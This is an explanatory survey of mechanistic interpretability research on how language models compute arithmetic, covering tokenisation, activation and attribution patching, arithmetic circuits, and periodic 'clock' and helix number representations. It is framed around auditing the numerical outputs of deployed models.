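# Mechanistic interpretability for auditing numerical computation in deployed language models

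## How a language model produces a number, and what an auditor would ask

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's output by the computation inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and many document-processing tools. These models routinely add numbers, total invoices and state which of two figures is larger. Nobody wrote the procedures they use to do this. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model predicts text well, and its arithmetic is a by-product. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a deployed model's figures, can check the figures without looking inside the model or can try to find out how the model arrives at them.

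Some deployed models write out intermediate steps or use a calculator tool. Interpretability research on arithmetic has mostly studied direct answers, which models give without doing either.

### From prompt to number

Given the prompt "143 + 81 =", a program called the tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments, symbols or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Ignoring spaces, the tokens here are 143, +, 81 and =. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

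A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information from one token position to another, always from earlier positions to later ones. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms information within one position. If h is the vector at some position and l is the number of the layer, then, apart from a rescaling step,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ, where mₗ = MLPₗ(hₗ₋₁ + aₗ)

and aₗ is what the attention heads contribute. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) uses essentially this notation. Because every contribution is a sum, researchers can remove or replace one term and watch what happens to the answer, and a good deal of interpretability work depends on that.

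After the last layer, a final linear map converts the vector at the last position (the equals sign) into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If 224 has the highest logit, it is the most likely output.

No step in this sequence is labelled "add", so finding where the model computes the sum requires experiments. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the final linear map after every layer instead of only the last, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. They mainly studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. Number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9, and the operands appeared in these outputs after certain attention steps in the middle of the model. The correct result appeared as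 early as layer 26 for small sums, but rose in the ranking only around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. The method does not detect everything the model uses. Each operand was the top token in somewhat less than half of the prompts, though the model plainly needs both, so at least one of them must often be present in a form that the final map does not decode.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of the computation in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, is needed for sums of the form A + B + C. They replaced the early-layer vectors with averages over other sums, then blocked nearly all attention between tokens. The tokens did not need to exchange any information specific to the sum before layer 15 (counting from 0). Layers 15 and 16 were enough to bring the operands to the last position, where all remaining work took place. With these restrictions, the model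 still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified the same two layers with a different method. They copied attention outputs from a run on one sum into a run on another, and found that the second operand arrives at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. Many findings about model internals lack this kind of agreement between methods.

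### One number, one token or several

Tokenisation determines how much of a sum the model must compute in one pass through its layers. Baeumel and colleagues give the example "347 + 231 =". A Llama 3 model receives 347 as one token and must produce 578 as one token, so it has to complete the whole addition in a single pass. A Gemma 2 model receives 3, 4 and 7 as separate tokens and produces only the 5 in the first pass, leaving the other digits to later passes. Producing one digit at a time isn't always easier, because the first digit can depend on a carry that starts in the units column. For example, 267 + 232 is 499, but 267 + 233 is 500.

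Model families differ widely in this respect.

| Model | Numbers that are a single token |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 to 361 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 999 |
| Gemma 2, Qwen | single digits only |

In longer numbers, the value a token stands for can depend on the length of the whole number. According to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator module into a language model, Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. So 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better at arithmetic when commas forced the grouping to start from the right, although the gap shrank in larger models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language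 Models* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments one token per digit consistently gave better arithmetic.

A model receives different tokens for the same amount written with and without a thousands separator. Much of the detailed work on mechanisms, including that of Mamidanna and colleagues, covers models that store a short number as one token, because these models produce the whole answer in one step. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the results hold for Qwen or Gemma.

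### Circuits, features and explanations

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given task. A candidate circuit for addition would be the attention heads that deliver the operands and the later MLPs that combine them.

Components are often too coarse to interpret because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions or learned units in the model's activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input or output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The feature is active when the text calls for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

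A mechanistic explanation has to name the components or features involved, state what each computes, and show how their outputs combine into the answer. Many published results stop short of this. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) say that their method can measure whether two kinds of problem engage the same units, but does not identify the procedure those units carry out.

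### Three things an auditor can ask

An auditor checking a number in a model's output can ask whether it is correct, how often the model gets such numbers right, and how the model computes them.

An auditor can check a single figure by comparing it with a trusted value. To estimate how often the model's figures are right, the auditor can run it on a test set and count the correct answers. The resulting percentage holds for inputs that resemble the test set, but they may need to resemble it more closely than one would expect. When de Varda and colleagues gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in several formats, median accuracy was 87.4% with digits ("44 + 22 =") and 36.4% with the numbers written out in English.

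Finding how a language model computed a number requires looking inside the model, because the explanation it generates of how it added two numbers can differ from what its features show.

The usual reason to ask how a model produces correct answers is that many mechanisms can give the same answers on a test set and different answers outside it. For example, one model might store a table of the 1,275 pairs of whole numbers with a sum below 50, and answer any other pair with the sum of the nearest pair in the table. A second model might add the two numbers it is given. Both would score 100% on a test set of sums below 50, and no amount of further testing in that range would distinguish them. But the table covers less than 13% of the 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

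The toy case does not need interpretability, because a few larger sums would expose the table immediately. When an auditor knows which inputs to try, testing them is the better method. But testing can miss a weak spot that is small or in an unexpected place. A mechanism that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of getting through 1,000 random test items without an error.

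Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran an experiment close to the toy case on a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Trained on a random 70% of the pairs and tested on the rest, it scored 100%. They then retrained it on everything except a square block of 441 neighbouring pairs centred on 50 + 50. This training set was larger than the first, and every number in the block still occurred elsewhere in it. The retrained model got sums near the edge of the block right but failed in the middle. When they shrank the side of the block from 20 to 10, the failures disappeared. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relied on similar sums from its training data and had not learned a rule. The random test could not have shown this, because every test sum had close neighbours in the training data.

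It is unclear how far that conclusion extends. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 showed similar holes, but these too are old models after narrow fine-tuning. There is also evidence that networks can get past memorisation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a small network that learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. The network soon reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs while failing on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new pairs rises sharply, which the paper interprets as a move from partial memorisation to a compact rule. Accuracy on the training pairs alone does not reveal this change. Hu and colleagues also tested modular addition, with selected pairs left out, and still found a wide gap between accuracy on training pairs and on new ones. *Semantic Deception* (2025) treats five-digit addition as a simple task for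 the best larger models, and notes that earlier studies support both generalisation and something like a lookup table.

A single model can also be about equally accurate on two kinds of prompt while relying on different parts of its network. Llama-3-8B completes "The sum of A and B is" correctly every time and gets 99.8% of word problems about John's and Jane's cookies right. A stripped-down version of the model, which Mamidanna and colleagues derived from bare sums, reproduced all of the correct completions but only 0.5% of the correct answers to the word problems and 0.1% of those to sums inside a line of Python code. The missing parts may only extract the sum from the story or code, which is the explanation the paper favours, so the results do not prove that the model has several ways of adding. Still, an auditor who had examined the mechanism only on bare sums could not assume that the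 same account covers word problems.

Outside arithmetic, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a model that worked from a schema (a description of the available data fields) with a baseline that had none. The baseline still reached 93.5% accuracy on field names. The two models differed by 5 percentage points in ordinary accuracy testing and by 17 points in a test of their internal behaviour. The 17-point gap depends on the paper's own rules for what counts as the intended algorithm, so it is better read as a sign that accuracy can conceal a difference than as a measure of its size.

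### Why not use a calculator?

When a prompt states the arithmetic explicitly, as in "143 + 81 =", an auditor can check the answer with a calculator, which takes almost no effort and is more reliable than any inspection of the model's internals.

In much deployed work, though, the prompt does not contain the expression, and someone has to derive it from a document. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found their 6-plus-9 feature active on a table of monthly revenue and costs, where the next cost entry is $35,820. They describe the column as rising by $8,970 a month from $26,880, which would give $35,850. In the first two months, however, costs are exactly 30% of revenue, and applying that rule to the new month gives $35,880. The printed figure matches neither result. A calculator can confirm both computations but cannot determine which one the entry should follow.

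The feature also activates on astronomical records and on academic citations, where a journal's volume number and founding date determine the year of publication. In all of these, the model chooses the operation and operands before it adds, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it chooses them.

### What an explanation has to pass

An auditor who does want to rely on a mechanistic explanation needs it to pass two tests.

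Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs. If layer 15 of Llama-3-8B delivers the second operand, overwriting its attention output with its output from another sum should push the answer towards that other sum, as Baeumel and colleagues found. If an explanation yields no such prediction, or the prediction fails, it may describe only the researcher's idea of how addition works, even if it names the right components.

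Stability is how consistently a method gives the same explanation when prompts, samples, settings or training runs change. This matters in practice because several of the most detailed methods analyse one prompt at a time. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the results to execution traces: they can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. Stability and accuracy do not guarantee each other. An accurate account of 57 + 39 may not apply to 58 + 39, and a method with a built-in bias can return the same wrong explanation for every sum.

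## Finding the components that do the arithmetic

To explain how a model adds, researchers first have to find the components that take part. The standard test, activation patching, replaces one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its value from another prompt and measures how much the answer changes.

### Swapping one activation

The test needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. De Varda and colleagues pair "44 + 22 =" with "44 - 22 =", whose correct answers are 66 and 22. For a model that has a single token for each answer, the procedure is:

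1. Run the model on 44 + 22 and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on 44 - 22 and record the logit difference, which is the logit of 66 minus the logit of 22.
3. Run 44 - 22 again, but overwrite one component's output, say that of the MLP in layer 20, with the value stored in step 1. The later layers then work with the altered value.
4. Record the logit difference again.

Suppose the logit difference is +6 on the addition, -4 on the subtraction and -1 after the swap. The swap raised it by 3 of the 10 points between the two prompts, so this MLP restores 30% of the preference for 66. Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every component shows how much of the preference each one restores. The logit difference is a better measure than the logit of 66 alone, because a component that raises the logits of all number tokens equally leaves the difference unchanged.

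De Varda and colleagues compare the two answers the model gives, whether or not they are correct. If the metric used the correct answers instead, it would identify units that favour the correct result even on problems the model gets wrong.

The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. Both prompts above contain 44 and 22, so a head that only copies 44 to the last position behaves almost the same way in both runs and scores near zero, even though the model could not add without it. Pairing 44 + 22 with 51 + 17 would reveal that head. A low score means only that a component does not carry the difference between the two prompts, and the model may still need it.

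### A faster estimate and its errors

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, so testing every neuron on one pair of prompts would take 36,864 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, the gradient calculation that training also uses. The score of component i is

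scoreᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ

where x is the original prompt (44 + 22), x′ is the altered one (44 - 22), aᵢ is the component's activation, and M is the logit difference or a similar metric. The gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ is the rate at which M rises with the activation, measured on x′. The formula assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole change.

The metric M often does not change linearly with a neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron's activation a is 1 on the subtraction and 3 on the addition, and M = (a² − 1)/10, then real patching raises M from 0 to 0.8. The gradient at a = 1 is 0.2, so attribution patching gives (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, half the true effect. If the activation on the subtraction were 0, the gradient there would also be 0, and the neuron would get a score of 0.

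Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into half the curvature of M times the squared change in activation, plus a smaller remainder. In the example, the first part is ½ × 0.2 × 2² = 0.4, which is the entire error. They found that in real models, most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component, so inspecting the component itself is little help in judging whether its score can be trusted.

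They also compared the estimates with real patching in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On a greater-than task, it was 20% in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in GPT-2. Correcting for curvature, which takes one more backward pass, reduced these errors to 8% and 34%, but it raised the error from 22% to 47% in another combination.

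Errors of this size can change which components a researcher reports. On a task about names in a sentence, one GPT-2 attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too low. A circuit made of the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have left it out. Researchers often shortlist components with attribution patching and then check them by real patching, but this check misses any head left off the shortlist.

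### From edges to a circuit

Replacing an MLP's output changes the input to every later component. To find out where the output matters, researchers patch a single connection, called an edge, between the MLP and one later component. They replace the MLP's term in the sum that component takes as input and leave the term unchanged in every other component's input.

The fast estimate also works for edges, where it multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scored every edge this way and pruned the lowest-scoring ones. Averaged over its tasks, this recovered circuits better than the existing methods, which relied on real patching. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If the neuron in the example moved evenly from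 1 to 3, averaging over five points (1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6) would give an estimate of 0.72, much closer to the true 0.8.

The scores do not show where the circuit ends, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. Researchers usually average each edge's score over all prompts, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves a target share of the model's performance, generally at least 80%, when they ablate everything else (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*). Others keep a fixed share. For example, De Varda and colleagues score units instead of edges and keep the top 1% of MLP units at the last position.

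Averaging assumes that the model handles all the prompts the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this by extracting one circuit from a dataset that was half sums and half questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mixed circuit preserved 0.92 of the performance on sums, as much as a circuit extracted from sums alone. It also preserved 0.70 on the box questions, where the sums-only circuit scored -0.17, worse than a model with every edge patched. About 15% of the mixed circuit's edges were shared with only the sums circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both.

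The mixed circuit therefore combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from its performance. Similarly, if a model handled sums with a carry differently from sums without one, a researcher looking for a single "addition" circuit could find one that performed well and miss the difference.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes an early circuit for a numerical task. They tested the GPT-2 small model on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make a valid ending. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of invalid endings from that of valid ones, and the full model scored 81.7%. They then altered the prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01. With this change, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours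 years after 1, and the score falls.

"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" works backwards from the output to find the components GPT-2 small uses to predict an end year later than a given start year. Among 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, the last four MLPs (8 to 11, counting from 0) and one head had the largest direct effects on the logits. Patching the edges into these MLPs identified six more heads in layers 5 to 8. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position, where the MLPs raise the logits of later years.

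Edge patching also showed that the MLPs have different roles. Patching MLP 10's direct edge to the logits lowered performance by 56%, while patching its routes through the later MLP lowered it by 16%. For MLP 8, patching the direct edge lowered performance by only 14% and patching the indirect routes lowered it by 39%, so it mostly provides input to the other three MLPs.

To check the circuit, Hanna and colleagues passed the real start year only through the circuit's paths and gave the rest of the model 01 instead. The score was 72.7%, about 90% of the full model's. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to -36.6%, so GPT-2 was giving more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

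The circuit also accounted for 88.9% of performance on a prompt about the price range of a luxury good, but only 67.8% on a rising list of numbers until Hanna and colleagues added another MLP and two heads. It was also active on some prompts where it should not have been. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should choose a number below 32, but it uses the same circuit and favours higher ones. Behavioural testing would also have found this error, but circuit analysis shows that it comes from the components that produce correct answers elsewhere.

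### From the operands to the result

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied activation patching to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and swapped activations between questions with different operands. The swaps had large effects in the first MLP at the operand tokens and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

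This suggests that attention brings the operands to the last position and late MLPs turn them into a result. But a late MLP might score highly just because it passes the operands on. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that carries only the result should leave the answer unchanged, because it replaces 32 with 32, while swapping one that carries operands should still disturb the answer.

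The table gives the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that comes from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token.

| | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results differ | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Results are the same | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs lose most of their effect when the result stays fixed, while the attention layers with the largest effects stay much the same. This is good evidence that the late MLPs produce information about the result. The late MLPs also matter less in other tasks. Their share in GPT-J was 8.7% when the model only had to retrieve a number from the prompt and 4.2% for factual questions such as which country a city is in. All four models are now old, and the study covers only single-digit results for the two LLaMA models because their tokeniser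 splits longer numbers.

Later work on Llama-3-8B agrees with this account and makes the attention part more precise. Mamidanna and colleagues used a restricted model that brings operands to the last position only in layers 15 and 16. They removed the 64 attention heads in those layers one by one, starting with the least important. With 59 heads removed, accuracy on A + B + C was still 95.5%. Three of the remaining five heads attend mainly to one operand each. The head for the first operand is in layer 16, and the heads for the second and third are in layer 15.

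In the restricted model, every position except the last receives no information about the other numbers, so the model cannot compute A + B at the position of B and add C later. It still gets nearly all the sums right. The model can therefore manage without a partial sum at an earlier position, though the full model may still compute one. Mamidanna and colleagues also cut the last position's attention to the other tokens in a single layer of the otherwise intact model. Performance dropped sharply on every task when they did this in layer 15, and on all but two tasks in layer 16.

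The restriction works less well on other tasks and models. The restricted model reproduced 85.4% of the full model's correct answers on A + B and 71.0% on multiplication. Similar restrictions on Pythia and GPT-J preserved 62.0% and 64.7% of correct answers on A + B, even though they allowed seven or eight layers for moving information instead of two.

The method of ablation mattered even more. Mamidanna and colleagues used averages taken only from sums with the same token in that position. When they tried four other ways of withholding early information, such as averaging over random tokens, the model reproduced none of the correct answers with any of them. They attribute this to some methods creating activations unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and others removing general processing that the model needs. A model can therefore fail after an ablation because the method disrupted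 it, even if the missing information wasn't essential to the sum.

### Do intermediate results appear inside?

To evaluate 2 + 3 * 3, a person would compute 9 first and then 11. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results such as this 9 inside the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B. They built 8,547 expressions with three operands from 1 to 9 and two operators, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly. Then they applied the model's final linear map after each layer to see which token ranked highest.

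The intermediate result was the top token at some layer in 2,799 cases, or 63.6%. It reached the top between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP rather than after attention. In the other 36.4%, the model may compute the intermediate result in a form that the final map does not decode, or it may reach the answer without computing it.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a value from the activations. It predicted the intermediate result well from the very early layers onwards, but this doesn't show that the language model had already multiplied the operands. Over all pairs of digits from 1 to 9, the formula 5a + 5b − 25 accounts for 88% of the variance in the product a × b, so a probe could do well wherever it can read the two operands.

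Neither method shows that the model uses the 9 to reach 11. Showing that would require replacing the 9 with another number during the run and checking whether the answer changes to match. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did intervene on precedence, by swapping some entries between the vectors at the plus and times signs. In several examples, this pushed the model towards the answer it would get by working from left to right, which for 2 + 3 * 3 is 15.

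The intermediate results are compatible with the findings of Mamidanna and colleagues, since the last position could compute 9 in one layer and 11 in a later one. It is less clear which attention layers supply the necessary information, because the precedence study lists layers 5, 11 and 19 in its text but 9, 13 and 19 in a caption.

### Separate circuits for arithmetic and language?

Components that matter for arithmetic might matter for any text. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they scored edges with the averaged-gradient method on 500 prompt pairs and kept the top 2.5% as its circuit. They then tested how well the model could do one task when only another task's circuit received the correct input.

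The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were relatively similar. The circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it was different, so the similarity does not come from the input alone. Arithmetic circuits overlapped little with circuits for language tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are", and performed poorly on those tasks. The broad pattern was the same whether the circuit was the top 5% of edges or the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of the performance on its own task.

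One of the ten tasks was to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, as in the prompt "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is". Neither the circuit for this task nor the circuit for calculation could fully support the other task. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may compute several terms at once instead of parsing the expression and then working through it. This is hard to reconcile with the intermediate results in Llama 3.2-3B, although stating the order of operations and following it are different tasks and could well use different components.

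The separation is probably real as a broad tendency, but how sharp it looks depends on how many edges are kept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 2.5% of edges for spelling out an expression also supported calculation reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this fixed size included edges the spelling-out task did not need. Overlap also counts every edge equally, so two circuits that share few edges can still depend on the same few important ones. The main experiments score only the first token of each answer, which is a small part of the output in the spelling-out task.

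### What a location leaves open

Patching shows where a change in activation affects the answer, but not which procedure the components carry out. Hanna and colleagues point out that their circuit could work as a lookup table, in which the heads pass on the start year, 32, and the MLPs raise the probability of the years that the model has memorised as later. They think the circuit's behaviour falls between memorisation and general mathematical ability, partly because GPT-2 fails at related tasks such as "less than".

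It is also unclear how the late MLPs in the study by Stolfo and colleagues compute their output. That output changes with the result, but the MLPs could store a table of sums, follow a general rule for addition, or combine many neurons that each apply a rough heuristic to some operands. In all three cases, replacing an MLP's output with its output on another addition problem would push the model's answer towards the answer to that problem. Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron in MLP 10 of GPT-2 computes greater-than, but the ten most important neurons together approximate it. They could see this only by examining how each neuron responds to different start years and which end years it favours.

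## What procedure the components carry out

Researchers have proposed two main accounts of what the late MLPs compute when a model adds. In one, the model stores each number as a set of angles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In the other, many neurons each apply a rough rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and the model outputs the number with the most combined support from these rules. Researchers have found evidence for both accounts in some of the same models.

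### Adding numbers by adding angles

A dial with ten marks, one every 36 degrees, can represent the digits 0 to 9. A number's position on the dial is the number times 36 degrees, minus any full turns. The dial has a period of 10, meaning that numbers 10 apart land on the same mark. The number 27 lands at 252 degrees (972 minus two full turns), and 48 lands at 288 degrees (1,728 minus four). The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, the mark for 5, so the last digit of 27 + 48 is 5.

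But 65, 75 and 175 all fall on that mark, so the model also needs at least a rough estimate of the sum to reach 75. Any estimate from 71 to 79 is close enough, because the nearest number ending in 5 is 75.

A dial with a period of 100 could supply the estimate. On it, 27 and 48 lie at 97.2 and 172.8 degrees, which add up to 270 degrees, the angle of 75. This dial would be enough for sums below 100, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in the angle would change the answer. With both dials, the coarse estimate can be a few units off without changing the answer.

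A network can store an angle θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. To add the angles α and β, it could use the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and a similar one for the sine. Each term in these formulas multiplies a value for α by a value for β. The residual stream only adds values, so another part of the model, most likely the MLPs, would have to at least approximate the multiplication.

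### Clocks and pizzas

This idea comes from research on small networks that learn only modular addition, where magnitude doesn't matter because the answer is a remainder. As Kantamneni and Tegmark recount in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that one-layer networks generalise on this task when they learn circular representations of numbers. Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed that such networks add angles. This procedure was later named the clock by Zhong and colleagues (2023), who also found networks that seem to use a different procedure, called the pizza.

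The pizza procedure treats the two points on the circle as arrows from the centre and adds them, which requires no multiplication. The combined arrow points halfway between the two, which is 270 degrees for 27 and 48. The MLP then doubles this angle to 540 degrees, which again is the mark for 5. If the operands lie opposite each other on the dial, as 2 and 7 do, the arrows cancel out and leave no angle to double, so the network has to rely on dials with other periods.

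Both procedures represent numbers as points on a circle, and both give correct answers. Finding circular representations in a model therefore doesn't show how the model combines the numbers.

### Periodic codes in GPT-2-XL

Findings about modular addition might not carry over to language models, because these models learn from general text and ordinary sums do not wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for periodic codes in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model they had fine-tuned on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of the held-out sums correctly.

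Zhou and colleagues measured how the output of each attention layer and each MLP changes the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, as if it had computed only that the answer, 108, is even. Other outputs raise the logits of numbers close to 108. The researchers then used Fourier analysis to break these patterns into regular waves. The strongest short waves had periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so they carry information about remainders. The long waves indicate the approximate size of the answer.

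To test whether the model needs both the long waves and the short ones (with periods of about 10 or less), researchers removed one kind at a time and measured accuracy again.

| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors depended on which waves were missing. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

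Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the magnitude while attention mainly works out the remainders. The attention results could have another explanation, because attention also carries the operands to the last position. If it carries them as periodic codes, the filter would remove those codes even if attention did no arithmetic with them.

Pretraining on text seems to supply the wave codes. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums alone, it developed none and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five training runs when they gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept these fixed.

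### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without any fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the vector at an operand's position is approximately

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where a is the operand and C is a matrix that they fit to the model's activations. The brackets contain nine values: the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of four dials. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, hence the name.

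To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first operand and replaced the vector at that operand with the helix for the right one. For comparison, they also tried the model's own vector for the right operand and a general-purpose summary that keeps the nine directions along which the vectors vary most. The table shows how much each replacement raised the logit of the correct answer at the layer where it worked best.

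| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | General summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the model's own vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the result is unlikely to be due only to the flexibility of fitting nine values. Multiplication and division seem to use information that the helix leaves out.

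In GPT-J, the vector at the last position also fits a helix for the sum, a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands' helices to this position, that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and that MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. They also modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons as combinations of waves in a, b and a + b. With all other neurons set to their averages, GPT-J was about 75% as accurate using the modelled values for these neurons as it was using their real values.

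Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, which is the central step in their account. They suspect that GPT-J uses the formula for cos(α + β), but something closer to the pizza procedure is also possible. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition. Its helix for a single operand works well, but its helix for the sum has less effect than in the other two models. They suggest that Llama may use additional procedures because its MLPs have a different design.

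Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested why a model might use dials. A straight line fits GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), so the model could in principle add by adding distances along it. When they tried this method, it got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. Even small deviations from the line make neighbouring numbers hard to tell apart.

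### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) patched neurons one at a time in Llama-3-8B's MLPs from layer 16 onwards. They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to preserve most of the model's performance on a given operation.

For each of these neurons they drew an operand plot, a grid with one operand on each axis in which every cell shows how strongly the neuron responds to that pair. A neuron that responds whenever the first operand is between 100 and 130 produces a band parallel to the second operand's axis. In a plot for addition, all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal line, so a neuron for sums between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal band, and one for sums ending in 5 produces thin diagonal stripes ten cells apart. A neuron that had memorised only 27 + 48 would produce a single dot, while the 6-plus-9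 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce a regular lattice of dots.

An operand plot shows only how a neuron responds, not how it affects the answer. To find that effect, Nikankin and colleagues applied the model's final linear map to the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a single operand and often don't raise the logits of any particular answers, so they probably prepare information for later layers.

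Together, a few rough rules can single out one number. Suppose four neurons respond to 27 + 48. One promotes numbers from 60 to 80, another promotes numbers from 70 to 100, a third promotes odd numbers, and the fourth promotes multiples of 5. The only number all four promote is 75.

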